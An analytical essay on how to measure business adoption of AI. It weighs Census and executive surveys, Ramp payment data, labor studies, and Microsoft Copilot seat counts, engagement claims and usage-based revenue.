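By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56% of the workforce. The BTOS counts each firm once, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a special edition of the survey from the winter of 2025–26 to measure adoption both by firm and by employment. In that edition, 18% of firms had adopted AI, and those firms had 32% of the employees.

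Multiplying the 10% of firms under the old question by 1.7 for the wording and by 1.8 for the weighting gives about 31%. This closes most of the gap with the worker surveys without relying on European data.

The share of people working at firms that use AI should be higher than the share who use it themselves, because a firm where one person in five uses AI counts as an adopter for all its employees. But firms that reported using AI employed 32% of the workforce, while the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals every quarter, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least nine workers in every hundred were using it at employers that had not reported any use.

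Some of them may work for the government, which the BTOS leaves out. Allen suggests other reasons. About one respondent in ten tells the Census Bureau they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and others may think the question is about serious use and not count an occasional email drafted with a chatbot. Employees also use AI without telling anyone, but Allen doubts that this still explains much, because executives themselves now report so much AI use.

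The worker survey also measures how often people use AI, which helps in judging seat counts. In November 2025, 35% of the workforce had used AI for work in the past week, but only 12% had used it daily.

### What executives report

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls senior executives, found in November 2025 that 78% of the labor force worked at firms using AI and 54% at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both figures are weighted by employment. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger recalled that an adoption rate close to 80% had attracted a lot of attention and had added to the impression that AI was arriving very fast, but that people had to check carefully to see how it was weighted.

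Weighting explains only part of the gap, because the Census figure weighted the same way was 32%. Executives may know about projects that the person filling in the Census form does not. They may also feel that a modern company ought to be using AI. Allen raises this second possibility and treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI, which seems right.

Other executive surveys have produced similar results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

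A McKinsey survey found that nearly nine in ten organizations use AI, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). More than a third of the respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary firms.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys. It covered nearly 750 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the executives belonged to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run every quarter. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

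Of these firms, 59% had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to spend something on it in 2026. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, but the average was $8.3 million because a few firms planned much larger amounts. Among firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology was too immature, and 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity twice. First they asked how much AI had changed output per worker. Then they asked separately how much it had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

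implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

When asked directly, executives credited AI with a 1.8% gain in labor productivity in 2025. Subtracting their estimates of AI's effect on employment from their estimates of its effect on revenue implied a gain of 0.6%, although the two methods should give similar results.

Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is delay, since better work may take a while to bring in more money. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026. But the 2026 number is a forecast by the same executives, so the two may match only because the executives were consistently optimistic.

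If delay doesn't explain the difference, respondents overstated AI's effect threefold when asked about it in general terms, even though no investors were listening. That would be a reason to discount what their colleagues say about productivity on earnings calls.

The team also checked these executives' forecasts of sales, prices and wages against what later happened at the same firms, and the forecasts were largely accurate. This gives only limited support to the executives' estimates of AI's effect on sales. They can look up last year's sales, but nobody has a record of what sales would have been without AI.

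The executives' answers, weighted to represent the economy, implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large firms expected to cut 0.7% of their staff because of AI, while small firms expected modest growth. The executives did expect routine clerical jobs to fall as a share of employment, by more than two percentage points over three years. Cutting labor costs was one of their weaker reasons for investing, rated 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.9 for making production more efficient.

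### What payment records see and miss

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. The best-known series is the Ramp AI Index, which Ramp compiles every month from the card payments, invoices and bank transfers of more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp's software reads the merchant's name and the line items on each receipt or bill. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month, so a company with 2,000 employees would count even if it bought only a single $20 subscription.

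By this measure, 56.8% of Ramp's customers had adopted AI in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, published the figure on November 11, less than two weeks after the month ended, which is faster than any vendor reports.

Ramp acknowledges that its index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, notes that it also misses AI features included in other software. For example, Ramp found in December 2025 that only 4.3% of businesses were paying Google for AI, but warned that it was probably undercounting firms that got Gemini with their ordinary Google office subscription.

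This last gap is serious for anyone studying enterprise software, because bundled AI is much of what the vendors sell. Ramp's published adoption table lists only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The index is therefore a good check on AI labs' claims about their business customers, but a poor one on the claims of Microsoft, Salesforce or SAP.

Ramp's customers are also unusual. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that firms choosing its products might be more likely to adopt AI anyway, and Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes them as more "tech-forward" than typical businesses. That report compares Ramp's 50.4% figure for AI adoption with the government's 18.9%. The FRED Blog nevertheless says that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, although the data support that claim only for Ramp's customers.

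Reweighting Ramp's data to match the country's mix of industries would not be enough to fix this, because even the lowest rate in Ramp's September table, 33.0% for hotels and restaurants, is above the Census Bureau's rate for the whole economy. The rate for small businesses on Ramp was 50.0%. Either the restaurants that use Ramp differ from other restaurants, or restaurants report less AI to the Census Bureau than they pay for, and probably both are true.

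The change in the index is more useful than its level, provided that Ramp's customers stay similar, but they may not have. Ramp's sample grew from about 30,000 businesses in the spring of 2025 to more than 85,000, and the company revised its methods in the summer of 2026. At that point, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced that the company would focus on how much firms spend, because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%." But Ramp's index rose by 12.1 points in the year to September, and at that pace it would take another three and a half years to reach 100%.

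The shift to spending was still a good idea, because the 57% adoption rate counts every paying firm equally, while a small number of firms account for most of the spending. Among firms that pay for AI, the median one spent $16.32 per employee in October, enough to buy a $30 Copilot seat for about half its staff. The top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this group, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending he can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

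Spending can also grow more slowly than use when prices fall. Among the businesses whose tokens Ramp tracks, spending on tokens rose 8.9% in the four weeks to October 23, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%.

Payment data also offer a hint about automation. Kharazian (2026) reasons in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that if AI agents were working around the clock, businesses would use nearly as many tokens on Sundays as on other days. An even spread would give Sunday 14.3% of the week's tokens. Its share was 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments and down from 9.8% in late 2025.

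He concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. That seems right for coding, but the conclusion is weaker for customer service, where even an unsupervised agent would do less work on Sundays if fewer customers made contact then.

### Jobs

Labor data measure the last link in the chain, but it is hard to tell how AI affected them. The simplest method is to ask firms. The Census Bureau has twice asked them how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased employment and 2.6% said it had decreased it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change.

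These figures are shares of firms, so a bank that cut 5,000 jobs and a bakery that added one would cancel out. But Tabarrok says the answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes a large hidden effect on employment less likely.

Among firms that reported changes, Bonney and colleagues found that those that had put AI into more of their business functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. How much workers used AI for their tasks made no significant difference once those two factors were accounted for. This is only an association, and firms that already planned to shrink may have bought AI to help them do it.

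If this holds up, though, vendors' counts of assistant seats are a poor predictor of job losses, and evidence that customers have integrated AI into their operations is a better one. Few firms had integrated it extensively last winter, when 57% of adopters used AI in three functions or fewer.

A second method links payments to staffing. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study by economists at Ramp and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, matched Ramp's payments with Revelio's records for more than 21,000 firms. It found that firms that adopted AI increased employment by about 10%, and that the increase included entry-level jobs. It is the only study here with data on both AI purchases and headcount. But growing firms have more money for AI and more reason to hire, and it is hard to be sure that any comparison fully accounts for this. Both companies also sell data or services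 to firms interested in AI.

The third method uses payroll or government records, and often compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks AI could do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, a large payroll processor. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the less exposed ones, even after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

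Other researchers have found almost no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Baslandze and colleagues also cite work by Gimbel and colleagues, who found no discernible shift in the mix of occupations in the US since the release of ChatGPT.

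These findings are compatible because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring them can leave everyone else's pay and hours unchanged. Whether AI caused the fall is still disputed. Software is highly exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then pulled back as interest rates rose.

An exposure score describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone there uses it. The 13% figure therefore relates exposure to employment without measuring use. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided that problem by asking workers what they used. But all three studies date from 2025, and adoption has risen considerably since.

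Job advertisements might give an earlier signal of AI adoption than payrolls. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, found that the share of firms with at least one posting that mentioned AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025. Among the 1% of firms with the most postings, half had at least one that mentioned AI. These shares are a biased measure of AI use, since a firm can give all its employees a chatbot without advertising for AI skills, and a firm with thousands of postings is more likely to mention AI in at least one of them.

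The labor figure that most easily makes headlines is the number of layoffs blamed on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, which they usually chose knowing that investors would read them. Citing efficiency gains from AI sounds better than admitting to overhiring or weak sales, and a company that sells AI agents can advertise them by crediting them with its own job cuts.

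The reasons companies give for layoffs can also understate AI's role. A company that fears a backlash may describe job cuts it made because of AI as restructuring, and one that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to explain.

The count comes to about 5,000 a month, while employers in the country lay off or discharge well over a million people in a normal month. Even if every attribution were correct, the effect would be hard to find in the totals. A forecaster who used this count to confirm vendors' claims about automation would be checking one set of corporate statements against another. Studies that rely on earnings calls to tell which firms have adopted AI have the same problem.

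### The sources compared

Each lag below is the time from the end of the measurement period to publication. The hype ratings reflect how much the respondent stands to gain from a high number.

| Source | Link measured | Frequency | Publication lag | Main bias | Exposure to hype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, AI use | Use, by firm | Every two weeks | About 18 days | Counts small and large firms equally; may miss minor use; wording changed twice | Low |
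| BTOS, special questions on jobs | Effects on jobs, in the firm's opinion | Twice so far | About ten weeks | Ignores the size of the change | Low to moderate |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Use, by worker | Quarterly | Up to several months | Relies on memory; covers generative AI only | Low to moderate |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Access | AI questions asked once by April 2026 | About three months | Employment weighting gives an upper bound | Moderate to high |
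| The CFO Survey | Payment, and effects in the executive's opinion | Quarterly panel; AI questions occasional | About two months | Respondents must guess what would have happened without AI | Moderate to high |
| Ramp AI Index | Payment | Monthly | About 11 days | Tech-forward customers; misses free and bundled AI | Low in the payments, moderate in Ramp's commentary |
| Payroll and government records | Jobs | Continuous records; occasional studies | Months, for a study | Other causes; exposure is not use | Low |
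| Layoffs attributed to AI | Jobs, by the company's account | As companies announce them | About a month, for Goldman's count | Companies choose the explanation | High |
| Vendors' seat counts | Payment | Quarterly at most, if the vendor chooses | 26 to 28 days | Own customers only; selective publication | High |

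## Whether paid seats show that people use AI

The seat count looks more like a count of AI users than any other figure vendors publish, because each paid seat belongs to one named person. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good product for testing whether paid seats show use, because Microsoft has published three seat counts for it, its list price is public, and government bodies in Britain and Australia have reported how often their staff used it.

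### Three counts and then a gap

Microsoft gave its first seat count for Copilot in January, after 26 months without one (Microsoft, 2026), and updated it in April (Microsoft, 2026) and July (Microsoft, 2026). The company gave no update on its October call. When an analyst asked near the end of that call whether the company had disclosed the Copilot numbers, Amy Hood confirmed that it had not (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

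| Earnings call | Paid Copilot seats | Share of commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Yearly value at $30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% | $5.4 billion |
| April 29, 2026 | Over 20 million | About 4.4% | $7.2 billion |
| July 29, 2026 | Over 30 million | About 6.5% | $10.8 billion |
| October 28, 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

The total number of commercial Microsoft 365 seats also grew, from 450 million in January to 470 million in October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

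Microsoft reported the number of Copilot seats after three quarters that each set a record for new seats, then left it out. Sellers tend to leave out disappointing numbers, so the omission is mild evidence that Copilot gained fewer seats in the summer than in the spring. But Microsoft still reported that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year, compared with more than sevenfold in July.

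The growth rates published with the seat counts are easy to misread. The 250% increase that Microsoft reported in April was in seat adds, the seats gained during the quarter, but the newsletter Workforce Training Executive Intelligence presented it as growth in total seats. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026), a post on a website for Microsoft administrators, made the same mistake with January's 160%. Because the 250% applies to seat adds, dividing the total of 20 million by 3.5 doesn't give the number of seats in the spring of 2025. The result, just under 6 million, therefore doesn't support Zitron's leaked count of 8 million.

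The April figures show that Copilot gained about 5 million seats in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 1.4 million in the same quarter of 2025. The 5 million was a record, so Copilot must have gained fewer in the last quarter of 2025. It therefore already had roughly 10 million seats or more at the end of September 2025, four months before Microsoft first published a count.

### What 30 million seats are worth

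At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $900 million a month, or $10.8 billion a year. But Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, reports that discounts have become the norm and that many customers pay 20% to 40% less. If every customer got such a discount, the seats would bring in between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion a year.

Even that range is rough, because some customers pay full price and the largest may get deeper discounts. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026), Accenture, with 740,000 seats, probably pays far less than list price. Customers who buy the E7 bundle pay one price for Copilot and several other products, so Copilot's share depends on how Microsoft allocates that price. The calculation also counts a full year's income from a seat sold on the last day of June, and leaves out the usage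 charges that Microsoft added to some Copilot features in July.

Reported revenue is too coarse to check the seat count. After discounts, the roughly 10 million seats that Copilot gained in the spring would bring in $540 million to $720 million a quarter. That is less than 2% of the $37.8 billion that the division then containing Copilot earned in quarterly revenue. Microsoft's total AI revenue can't replace a seat count either. In April the company said its AI business was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion. The 20 million seats Copilot then had could account for less than a fifth of that, even at list price.

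The low price also weakens the argument that companies wouldn't pay for seats they don't use. Suppose an employee costs $50 an hour. A seat that costs $18 a month after a 40% discount then pays for itself if it saves 22 minutes a month. A firm could buy seats for everyone, have only a third of its staff use them, and still break even if each user saved a little over an hour a month.

### What inflates the count and what it misses

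Large orders make the seat count rise unevenly. In July, Microsoft named 14 customers with purchases or rollouts of at least 60,000 seats. NHS England's covers 505,000 people, EY's 400,000, KPMG's more than 276,000 and HSBC's 200,000. Together, the 14 account for about 2 million seats, or about a fifth of the quarter's growth if all of them were new that quarter. An employer that buys for its whole staff also gives seats to many people who never asked for one, so use per seat may fall as such orders become more common.

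Pilots add seats that customers may not keep, and most of the companies Forrester spoke with in early 2026 were still running pilots. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether customers were still mostly running pilots or had moved to broader deployments. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, pointed to faster uptake but gave no breakdown. Earlier in the call, he had said that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office workers had grown by nearly 75% in a quarter, but he did not say how many there were.

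Bundles are also hard to adjust for. If the Copilot count of 30 million includes E7 seats, they could make up anywhere from a small part to a third of it. In October, Microsoft still said only that there were "millions" of E7 seats.

The count also misses a lot of AI use. Microsoft said in January that "multiples more" people used the free Copilot Chat, which suggests at least twice as many as had paid seats, or 30 million. Paid and free users together would then have equaled at least a tenth of commercial Microsoft 365 seats, three times the share with a paid seat. The count also leaves out consumer subscriptions, as Foley points out. It excludes employees' own ChatGPT accounts and the 4.7 million paid subscribers that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, had in January. Microsoft was also adding its security assistant to E5, its premium office plan, that month, so some customers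 got another AI product without buying an AI seat.

Seat counts therefore overstate how many license holders use Copilot and understate how many workers use AI. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Microsoft's engagement claims

Microsoft has responded to doubts about whether customers use the seats they pay for by reporting growth rates. In January, it said daily active users had risen tenfold in a year and conversations per user had doubled. In April, it said queries per user were up nearly 20% in a quarter, and in July, that conversations per user had again nearly doubled in a year. In October, it said daily users had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft didn't give the base figures for any of these rates. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, notes that the company gave the October growth figures instead of new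 user numbers.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calls such numbers "meaningless" without baselines. That is a little harsh, because the number of paid seats sets an upper limit. If the January figure covers only people with paid seats, at most 15 million of them used Copilot daily at the end of 2025, and at most 1.5 million did a year earlier. The actual numbers could be much lower. A rise from 300,000 to 3 million daily users would also be tenfold, and would leave four in five seats unused on a typical day.

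October's figures are more encouraging. Copilot had roughly 10 million seats or more in September 2025. Unless seats grew even faster in the summer of 2026 than in the spring, there were no more than about 40 million a year later. Seats would then have grown about fourfold at most while daily users grew more than fivefold, so the share of seats in daily use probably rose. However, Microsoft had just merged the business and consumer versions of Copilot, so its daily users may include people without a paid seat.

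One statistic is given as an absolute number, but it is a poor guide to use. Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, logs Copilot interactions. Microsoft reported 24 billion of them "this quarter" in January, 35 billion to date in April and more than 50 billion to date in July. The 24 billion was probably also a running total, because otherwise the next quarter's total was at most 11 billion, less than half as many. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros explains that the log also includes events no one asked for, such as summaries that Word generates automatically.

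### How often license holders use Copilot

Some of the best public data on use per license come from a British government pilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports data from Microsoft's dashboard on 1,000 licenses from October to December 2024. In an average week, 64% of license holders used Copilot at least once. On an average working day, 30% used it, and the daily share peaked at 50% early in the pilot. The average license holder took 72 actions in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day.

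With 30% of licenses used on a given working day and 64% in a given week, weekly users averaged about 2.3 days of Copilot use per week (5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.64). About 70% of the licenses had gone to volunteers, who were probably keener than the average employee. The evaluation found that Copilot saved small amounts of time on most kinds of task, but found no evidence that this had raised productivity.

The trade department was one of 12 organizations in a larger trial with 20,000 licenses. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an adoption rate of about 80% for the whole trial, counting anyone who used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days. The rate peaked at 83%, which would have passed Microsoft's 80% threshold for "high usage," even though seven in ten of the trade department's licenses went unused on an average working day.

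The same trial shows why surveys of license holders tend to report higher usage than logs. Only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used Copilot at all, while the dashboard showed about 20% inactive in a typical month. Part of that gap comes from the different time periods, but people who ignore a tool are also less likely to answer questions about it. At the trade department, staff who were given licenses at random held about 30% of all licenses but submitted only 18% of the diaries that the evaluators used.

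Other government evidence relies on such self-reports. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that one in three users said they used Copilot daily. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* adds that 46% chose "a few times a week" and 21% "a few times a month," and that executives were overrepresented. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 British staff, of whom just under half answered the user survey. It concluded that staff had widely adopted Copilot. However, Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) notes that the department did not allocate licenses at random or collect data before the trial.

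Evidence from companies in 2026 is sparser and less favorable. Based on rollouts it has reviewed, Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software licensing, tells them to expect 30% to 55% of purchased seats to be used weekly during the first year. It says use is higher in the launch month. Groups with a specific task and a manager who followed up used Copilot two to three times as much as groups in all-staff launches. The firm helps customers negotiate with vendors, so it benefits when customers believe they have bought too many seats.

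| Evidence | Kind of data | Share of license holders using Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, late 2024 | Dashboard | About 80% in a month |
| Department for Business and Trade, late 2024 | Dashboard | 64% in a week, 30% on a working day |
| Digital Transformation Agency, 2024 | Self-reports | One in three daily |
| Redress Compliance, 2026 | Adviser's review of rollouts | 30% to 55% in a week |
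| Surveys cited by Digital Trends | Surveys | 20% to 30% in a week |

At the weekly usage rates in the table, 30 million seats imply between 6 million and 19 million weekly users. This range is so wide that seats could have doubled between January and July without any increase in weekly users. That would have happened if 64% of the 15 million seats were in weekly use in January and 32% of the 30 million in July, though Microsoft's growth in daily users makes this unlikely. The seat count is best read as an upper limit on the number of people using the paid product, with perhaps a third to a half of seats in use in a given week.

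### The same seat, a stronger model

The British and Australian figures are also for an older version of Copilot. In late 2024, civil servants mostly used it to summarize meetings and draft or summarize emails. By April 2026, a version that edits documents directly had become the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft counted 625 updates to Copilot in a year. In June it released Cowork, which completes multi-step tasks, to all customers. Nadella said in October that Microsoft was adding value to the subscription with each new model release. The list price was still $30 in April.

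The number of seats can therefore stay flat while people do much more with AI. Suppose Calder Mutual, the invented insurer, has 1,000 seats and 150 weekly users, and each user has the assistant complete ten tasks a week, two of which a person would otherwise have done. A year later, a better model completes 20 tasks a week for each user, eight of which a person would otherwise have done. Calder has automated four times as many tasks without buying another seat.

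But access to a stronger model doesn't mean people use it. In October, 90% of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that picks a model by quality, speed and cost, so a simple request may well go to a cheaper one. Some advanced features carry usage charges on top of the seat price, and employees may stick to what they know. During the trade department's pilot, no more than 7% of license holders used Copilot in Excel on any one day, and the same was true of PowerPoint. Microsoft said in October that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, which suggests that habits are changing, but it again gave no starting figure.

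### Whether automation would shrink the count

If AI replaces workers, seat counts could fall, because an employer that cuts a job no longer needs that person's software license. Suppose Calder's AI customer service agent became good enough for the company to let 200 clerks go. At the next renewal, the vendor would lose 200 seats for its base software, and about 50 for the assistant if clerks had it at the same rate as other employees. By this reasoning, fast growth in assistant seats suggests that AI is helping workers more than replacing them.

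Microsoft's results show no such decline so far. The company reported year-over-year growth in commercial Microsoft 365 seats of 6% on its January, April and July calls, and 5% on its October call. Hood linked the October figure partly to weaker sales execution. Most of the growth came from small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, so it is weaker evidence about office jobs at large companies, where Copilot is selling fastest. Still, Microsoft said seats had grown in every customer segment.

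A possible early sign comes from Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales, customer service and finance. In April, Hood reported weaker renewals as customers divided their spending between seats and usage charges. Dynamics revenue growth, adjusted for exchange rates, slowed from 17% that quarter to 12% the next. Customer service is a natural place for agents to replace people, but Hood did not say that customers had cut staff. She also mentioned longer sales cycles and a strong comparison quarter.

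Growth in paid seats can't rule out modest job losses from AI. The American finance executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Even if a 0.4% cut happened worldwide and removed the same share of Microsoft 365 seats, Microsoft would lose about 1.8 million of 450 million seats, while it was adding more than 20 million a year. A visible fall in seats wouldn't show that AI was the cause either, because companies cut staff for many reasons. Microsoft's headcount was 2% lower in July than a year earlier, and Foley reports that the company was looking for savings to help pay for data centers.

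The link between seats and people may weaken. According to Foley, Microsoft officials believe customers will one day buy licenses for software agents as they do for people. If Microsoft then counted both kinds of license together, a company that replaced 100 employees with 150 agents could appear in the figures as a growing customer.

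## Whether usage-based revenue shows how much work AI does

Microsoft increasingly charges for AI by usage as well as per user. In April 2026, Satya Nadella told analysts that any business the company runs on per-user licenses "will become a per-user and usage business," according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). This should help anyone trying to measure use, because agents consume credits only when they run, whereas a per-user license brings in the same revenue whether or not anyone uses it.

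A seat count supplies only S in the formula for automated tasks, A = S × d × u × n × r. When a vendor charges by the task, dividing its usage revenue by the price per task gives S × d × u × n, the number of tasks the AI completed. An analyst then has to guess only r, the share of those tasks that a person would otherwise have done. But vendors rarely publish both the revenue and the price, and the price of AI work has been changing very fast.

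### How closely usage charges follow use

Usage charges tend to come out of a different budget from seat charges. On Microsoft's October 28 earnings call, Nadella said that IT departments typically pay for Copilot subscriptions, while the business units that use agents pay for consumption (*Microsoft Corporation*, 2026). At Calder Mutual, the invented insurer, the head of customer service would see the agent's $2 charges on her own monthly bill and could switch the agent off if its answers were poor.

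Some customers must keep paying even if they use less. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. Such a minimum commitment can make cloud revenue as insensitive to use as revenue from seat licenses.

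Supply can also hold usage revenue down. Microsoft said in October that customers wanted more computing than it could provide. Revenue from Foundry, its service for building AI applications and agents, beat expectations partly because engineers had made the company's chips work more efficiently, which freed up capacity to sell. When computing is short, revenue depends on how much Microsoft has available, and growth can speed up because a data center opened on time.

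### Microsoft's credit figures

Microsoft sells much of its metered AI in credits. In October it reported that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits had grown by more than 75% over the quarter. It also reported that the credits customers spent on agentic features on GitHub, its platform for software developers, had more than doubled since usage-based billing began. Directions on Microsoft dates that change to June 1, so the doubling took up to five months. Millward omits the start date, so the doubling could easily be mistaken for growth in a single quarter.

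Neither rate comes with a starting figure. A 75% rise could take Microsoft from 400 customers to 700, or from 40,000 to 70,000. Microsoft's starting figure was probably small, because the company had added usage charges to some Copilot features only in July, the first month of the quarter.

The Copilot figure also counts customers rather than credits, so a bank that runs agents all night counts the same as a dental practice that briefly tried one. Credits consumed could have grown by much less than 75% if most of the new customers were experimenting, or by much more if existing customers were expanding their use.

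A change in billing can raise revenue even if nobody changes how they work. On the October call, Brad Reback, an analyst at Stifel, said that moving GitHub from seats to consumption had "unlocked a ton of revenue growth." A developer might give an agent 100 tasks in May under a flat subscription and another 100 in June under metered billing. If the June tasks exceed what her subscription includes, Microsoft earns more from her even though she uses AI as much as before. A forecaster should treat the switch as a break in the revenue series, much like the Census Bureau's change of question. The GitHub credit figure avoids this problem because it starts from the switch.

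Millward reports that Microsoft was due to turn on usage-based billing by default from December 1 for Copilot Business, a license for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, though the resellers who manage these licenses can set it to zero. Many small firms could therefore start using credits without deciding to buy them, and that alone could make Microsoft's next count of credit customers jump.

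A figure from April is more useful because it gives a share of customers. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft said that 60% of the customers for its customer service software were buying usage credits. Customers may not use the credits they buy, but the figure at least shows that metered AI had reached most of one product's customers. Progress elsewhere may be slower. Amy Hood said in October that she expected "a slower move outside of coding."

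### Price and quantity

Even a full series of usage revenue in dollars would not show how much work AI does, because revenue is a price multiplied by a quantity:

R = P × Q

Here R is revenue, P the average price of a unit of work, and Q the number of units. Comparing two dates gives

Q₁/Q₀ = (R₁/R₀) ÷ (P₁/P₀)

If revenue triples and the price stays the same, the quantity of work triples. If the price also falls to a third of what it was, the quantity rises ninefold.

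The price of AI work has been falling much faster than that, at least by one measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. OpenAI's o3-mini model, released in January 2025, could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

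Microsoft said in October that Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year. If revenue exactly tripled while the price of work at a fixed quality fell to one-thirteenth, customers could have bought 39 times as much of that work (3 × 13).

That is an upper limit at this rate of price decline, and the actual increase was probably far smaller. Suppose Calder spent $1,000 a month last year to summarize 10,000 documents with a model that cost ten cents a document. A model of the same quality now costs about 0.77 cents a document, so if Calder triples its budget, it could summarize 390,000. It almost certainly does not have that many documents, and is more likely to pay for a better model. If the better model also costs ten cents a document, Calder's $3,000 buys 30,000 summaries, three times as many as before and presumably better ones. If it costs 15 cents, the number of summaries only doubles.

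Buyers seem to move to more expensive models. Hood said that Foundry earned more per token in the September quarter than Microsoft had expected, and she credited high-quality models. In Ramp's payment data, however, the average price per token fell by about a fifth in four weeks, as the number of tokens grew much faster than spending. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different customers and periods, and Hood was comparing with a forecast. But they show that a forecaster can't assume the same price trend for every vendor.

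Vendors may also keep some of the savings. Microsoft said it had increased the throughput of its Copilot workloads by more than 50% in a quarter, so each request needs about a third less computing. But a customer who pays by the credit benefits only if Microsoft charges fewer credits per task or lowers the price of a credit. Hood said profit margins on individual products had improved, mainly in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, which suggests the company is keeping some of the savings.

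Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. A commenter on their article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. This seems right for most office work. If the model accounts for a tenth of the cost of handling an insurance claim, making the model 13 times cheaper lowers the total by only 9%.

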